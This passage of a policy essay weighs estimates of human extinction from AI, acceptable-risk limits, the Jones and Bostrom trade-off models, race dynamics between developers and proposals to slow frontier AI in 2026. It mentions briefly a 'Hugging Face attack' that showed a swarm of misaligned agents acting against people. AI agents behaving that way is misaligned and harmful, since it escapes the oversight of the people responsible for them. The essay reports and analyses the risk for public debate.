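Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to researchers or companies forecasting extinction. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do has to justify it with reasons the public can examine. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before they gave up any freedoms. Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all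 three fail for extinction by AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, the reference classes people have proposed include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Gold similarly contrasts AI with Covid, for which epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology.

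Deaths that AI has already caused don't provide a reference class either. titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to establish a trend. Extrapolating from them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's AI, not the future systems people worry about.

A forecaster can instead rely on a **well-tested theory**. Nobody has recorded an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Scientists also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to ruin global agriculture. Together these give a defensible probability. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation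 as a human brain, but even if they are right, this doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control.

That leaves **personal judgement**, and forecasters' judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasoning, they found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

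A forecaster's good record doesn't justify these judgements, because it is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the exact probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score. With the stricter logarithmic score, it would still take about a hundred million.

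They also think that estimates are probably too high, partly because people who fear AI are drawn to both AI safety and forecasting. Another of their reasons is less convincing. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so they infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But as they concede in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the average of the range. When the uncertainty is lopsided, as in the example of the 16 combinations, the average is well above the typical value.

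### Acting without a reliable number

Many people who give estimates would accept much of this. Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. He warned that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discusses AI with already worry about it.

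He thinks guessing is still worthwhile, because people's decisions imply bets about the future even when they state no odds. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would prevent a £1 trillion loss. Ministers have to accept or reject it even if they refuse to discuss probabilities, and if they reject it as too expensive, they are acting as though the chance of needing it is below one in a thousand.

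*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, pointed out that they make forecasts too. They say the risk is not "urgent" or "serious" and that restricting AI development would probably increase it, and she asked by how much. People also understand words like "serious" very differently. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15% as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was about a thousand times too high to be called optimistic. They take Khan's remark as a reason to stop giving numbers, but if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known how worried she was.

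One of Hickman's own examples shows how numbers can expose contradictory beliefs, though this isn't quite what she intended. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% probability, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These estimates can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's starting estimate. The contradiction would have stayed hidden if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead.

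Hickman also argues that changes in a forecast carry information. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasts can be useful for wars, which have a long history and visible preparations. It doesn't answer the complaint about extinction forecasts, which have never been tested against a similar event.

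The most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from a reader, who argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restricting AI would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the risk is zero. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, but they don't state the range. The reader asked whether the policies should also do enough good if the risk is high. A measure that suits a risk of one in 10,000 could be far too weak for a risk of one in ten.

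They also omit the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for deciding what a state may do to its citizens, but it isn't evidence about the size of the danger, and people who never agreed to run the risk could say the developers bear the burden.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single figure, whether Carlsmith's 5% or Hubinger's 10%, is reliable enough to justify a law by itself, but as their critics point out, people who decline to give a number still have to make a decision. A range such as Carlsmith's 1% to 40% accurately reflects how little he knows, and it can still be useful, because a precaution worth taking at a 1% risk is also worth taking at any higher risk in the range.

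Even a reliable number might not help much. Harford retells a story about planners at a big maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They may have got the total exactly right, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that learned that the chance of extinction was 8% still wouldn't know what to do about it. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it may be better to choose a safety strategy by estimating the risk under each one. If the chance were 8% with no change of course and 3% after a two-year pause, the comparison would matter more than either figure, and the pause would still be safer even if both figures were double the true values.

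## How much extinction risk could be justified

A government that knew how far a pause would reduce the chance of extinction would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk was acceptable. The same problem arises in two parts of the recklessness test, which concern whether the risk is substantial and whether anything justifies it. Regulators of dangerous industries have faced such questions for decades, and some have given numerical answers.

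### The limits for factories and nuclear plants

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of death an industry imposes on members of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

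The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals are stricter. Under them, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents, an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

The table compares these limits with three extinction estimates, each spread evenly over its period.

| Estimate or limit | Yearly risk to each person | Compared with the UK limit |
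|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's minimum, 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | About 100 times |
| AI experts in 2022, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | About 4 times |
| UK limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Equal |
| Superforecasters in 2022, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | About half |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million | One hundredth |
| US goal for sudden deaths near reactors | 1 in 2 million | One two-hundredth |

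Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call accepting even a 10% chance of extinction "wholly inconsistent" with how people manage other risks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a ban, but the comparison supports their claim. The superforecasters' estimate is below the British limit but about 100 times the American goal. Under the British rules, a company below the limit would still have to take every reasonable precaution.

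Regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. A limit on each person's risk treats a factory that kills one of its 10,000 neighbours every year the same as one that kills all 10,000 once in 10,000 years, because each neighbour's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year in both cases. But the second factory's accident would wipe out a town, overwhelm the hospitals and destroy trust in the regulator. The British guidance therefore adds a separate limit for major sites, where an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Dutch guidelines require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely.

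Nobody designed these rules for extinction. If the British limit for 50 deaths fell in proportion to the number killed, it would allow one extinction in about 800 billion years, and no one could prove that any activity was that safe. But the reasons for strictness are even stronger for extinction, because it would leave nobody to rebuild and change the rules, as survivors do after an ordinary disaster, and would prevent all later generations from existing.

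Even the superforecasters' estimate, a 1 in 260 chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, seems substantial for a harm this severe. A developer could reply that it is responsible only for the risk it adds, but adding just 1% of that risk would still mean over 300,000 deaths on average.

### What economic growth could justify

A substantial risk isn't reckless if the benefits justify it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) models the choice as a trade between growth and survival. In his model, people choose how many years to run advanced AI, and each year raises consumption per person by about 10% but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity.

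Another year is worth it as long as

g ≥ δ × v,

where g is the growth AI brings in a year, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, because they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. The first year is therefore a good bet, since a gain of 10% outweighs a loss of 1% × 6, or 6%.

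As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
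| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Economists commonly use all three values, so the model can justify a one in three chance of extinction or almost none, depending on which is used. It is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2% a year, the expected loss is 12%, more than the gain, so people should never start. Jones says he made up both risk levels to illustrate the trade-off.

On Jones's figures, AI would have to bring growth of more than 6% a year to be worth using at all if the extinction risk is Hubinger's minimum. American growth has averaged about 2%. Growth of 0.03% would be enough if the risk is the superforecasters' average rate.

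When γ is 2 or more, wealth can improve a life only up to a limit. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than today, which would justify taking a one-time extinction risk of at most 14%.

Future generations make no difference in this simple model, because they share the higher consumption as well as the danger. But the model leaves out the option of getting the same growth later and more safely, which is what advocates of a slowdown want.

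### What longer lives could justify

Jones found that much larger risks could be acceptable if AI reduced deaths from disease and ageing. People would then be accepting a risk to their lives in return for longer ones, and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does.

Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever

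(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years and on valuing the last of those years as much as the first. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, and elsewhere he discounts the future by 3% a year. The table combines these assumptions and keeps his constant death rates.

| Average life left if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk, all years equal | Highest acceptable risk, discounting by 3% a year |
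|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

Even 15% is more than Hubinger's minimum. But all four figures are for a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, and most people who want a slowdown would accept building it later.

About 170,000 people die every day, and deaths would continue while we waited to build superintelligence. If people have 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, 2.5% of them die each year. With a 10% risk of extinction today, waiting a year would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk below about 7.8%. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of humanity a year, and at that rate lowering the risk to 9.3% would be enough.

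Bostrom's calculations usually favour a delay of less than ten years, or none if the initial risk is low. He suggests moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If Dario Amodei is right that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, Bostrom's reasoning supports taking that time.

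*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now. In the version he posted online for comments, Bostrom stresses that a complete answer would have to consider other things too. One reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and said that concern for one's children favours a later date for superintelligence, while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one.

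### Who agreed to the gamble

A heart patient decides for himself whether to have surgery. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), gives an example in which someone else proposes the risk. A taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing you and your family. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks for your consent, which Sam Altman has not done with the world's eight billion people.

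Häggström wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, but no country has held such an election. He doesn't think each person should have a veto, because that would stop almost any large project.

The argument also applies to a ban, because an 80-year-old who would gladly take Bostrom's gamble hasn't agreed to forgo it. People's interests also differ. In Jones's model, the poor should accept more risk than the rich because extra income does more for them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. These differences are a reason not to leave the choice to a few executives, whichever way the public would vote.

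Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them.

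Counting future generations makes the stakes far larger. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. A one in a million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, and it would be worth delaying superintelligence for decades to remove that chance. Häggström sees merit in this reasoning but now considers it an "impractical detour", because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. The reasoning matters more as a reply to Bostrom, whose case for moving quickly depends on leaving out future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

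### Whether rivals are an excuse

The developers' main defence is that someone else would build superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues write that Elon Musk has given this reason for taking part. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but a company that slows alone loses. Whether this description is right depends on how much the companies fear extinction.

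In a simple model, two developers can each stop or race. If both stop, they later build superintelligence safely, and each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, it wins unless its AI kills everyone, which has a 15% chance. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but their haste raises the chance of extinction to 20%. Winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth 0. The table shows a developer's average score under three views of how bad extinction would be.

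| What happens | Extinction scores 0 | Extinction scores −500 | Extinction scores −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races and its rival stops | 85 | 10 | −65 |
| It stops and its rival races | 0 | −75 | −150 |
| Both race | 40 | −60 | −160 |

A developer that thinks extinction is no worse than losing should race no matter what its rival does. If both think this, both race and score 40, although each would have scored 50 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by breaking a promise to stop, so they need a law with penalties.

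At −500, the developer would rather stop if its rival stops, but would rather race if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side will stop if it is confident enough that the other will. In this example, stopping is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more than 27% likely to stop. At −1,000, it should stop even if its rival races.

In the example, the prisoner's dilemma disappears once extinction is about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. A chief executive who says AI might kill everyone presumably thinks extinction is much worse than that. He might still race because he distrusts his rivals, but he should then be eager for ways to check what they are doing. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, which fits an assurance game.

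The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be sure that all of them will stop. If each of five rivals is 75% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all five stop is only 24%. One of them may also care much less about extinction than the rest.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to pause together. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause under set conditions, let a single auditor test all their models and pause if any failed, or be required by law to pause. A shared auditor could be enough in an assurance game, but developers in a prisoner's dilemma would need a legal requirement. On 4 September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter published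 by the New York State Assembly (2026).

### What one company adds to the danger

In the example, the second developer raises the risk of extinction from 15% to 20% by joining the race. Anthropic claims to have the opposite effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes several ways it could happen. Rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He also asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice.

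But Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured which effect is larger. If an extra year would greatly reduce the danger, as he believes, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by a year could do great harm. He can reply that lost time matters only if researchers could have used it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That defence no longer works, since he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

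Anthropic therefore has a plausible case that it makes the world safer, but outsiders can't check it. Meta and xAI, which received Ds in the 2025 AI Safety Index, would find it harder to make that case. Even a company that adds little to the total risk isn't excused, because raising the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point causes about eight million deaths on average.

### The proposals to slow down

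On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever. According to Axios, OpenAI helped shape the wording.

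The letter's signatories ask for less than some coverage implied. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they say the world may need "the option to buy time". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they didn't want a pause yet. Still, the letter undermines the claim that the companies are racing simply because their staff want to, since the signatories blame "intense competitive pressure" and say no company can slow down alone.

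Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "building it too fast is reckless" and that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. Companies would continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

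His three steps are outside evaluators, industry coordination and international cooperation. The evaluators matter most for the race defence, because they could give each company a reason to believe the others. They would have access like an employee's, as supervisors sometimes have inside banks. Companies might need governments' help to coordinate, because the law makes some such agreements difficult.

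In his November sequel, Amodei turned this into principles for legislation. One would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, but they are far short of the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference.

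Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US government seeks a deal with China. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This condition puts the burden of proof on the people who want to stop, whereas Häggström thinks developers should have to show the risk is small before they go ahead.

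### The case against slowing down

The most serious objection is that China would take the lead. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, agree that if America paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

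A slowdown might shrink the American lead less than these figures suggest, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies waited longer to release new models, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the gap might stay the same or even grow. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. 80,000 Hours puts America's AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

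Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that ordinary safety measures cost too little to decide the race. But a halt of several years would need China's agreement, and probably everyone else's. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities. They concede that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

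Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, and he hopes such measures will widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory in the state-run Global Times. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed his criticism in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Both outlets have an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real. An assurance game requires each side to believe the other would stop, and China has little reason to believe that about a rival that says it wants a bigger lead. If no deal is possible, however, a bigger lead would give American developers more time to spend on safety.

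Other objections concern who would lose and who would profit from a slowdown. About 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a sudden halt could hurt people who have never worked in the industry. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new competitors that couldn't afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Lawmakers could address much of this by exempting small developers and having someone other than the companies choose and pay the evaluators.

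These are good reasons to design a slowdown carefully, and the China objection is a good reason not to stop alone for years. But none of them justifies refusing a delay of a few months if America would still keep its lead and the delay would greatly reduce the chance of extinction.
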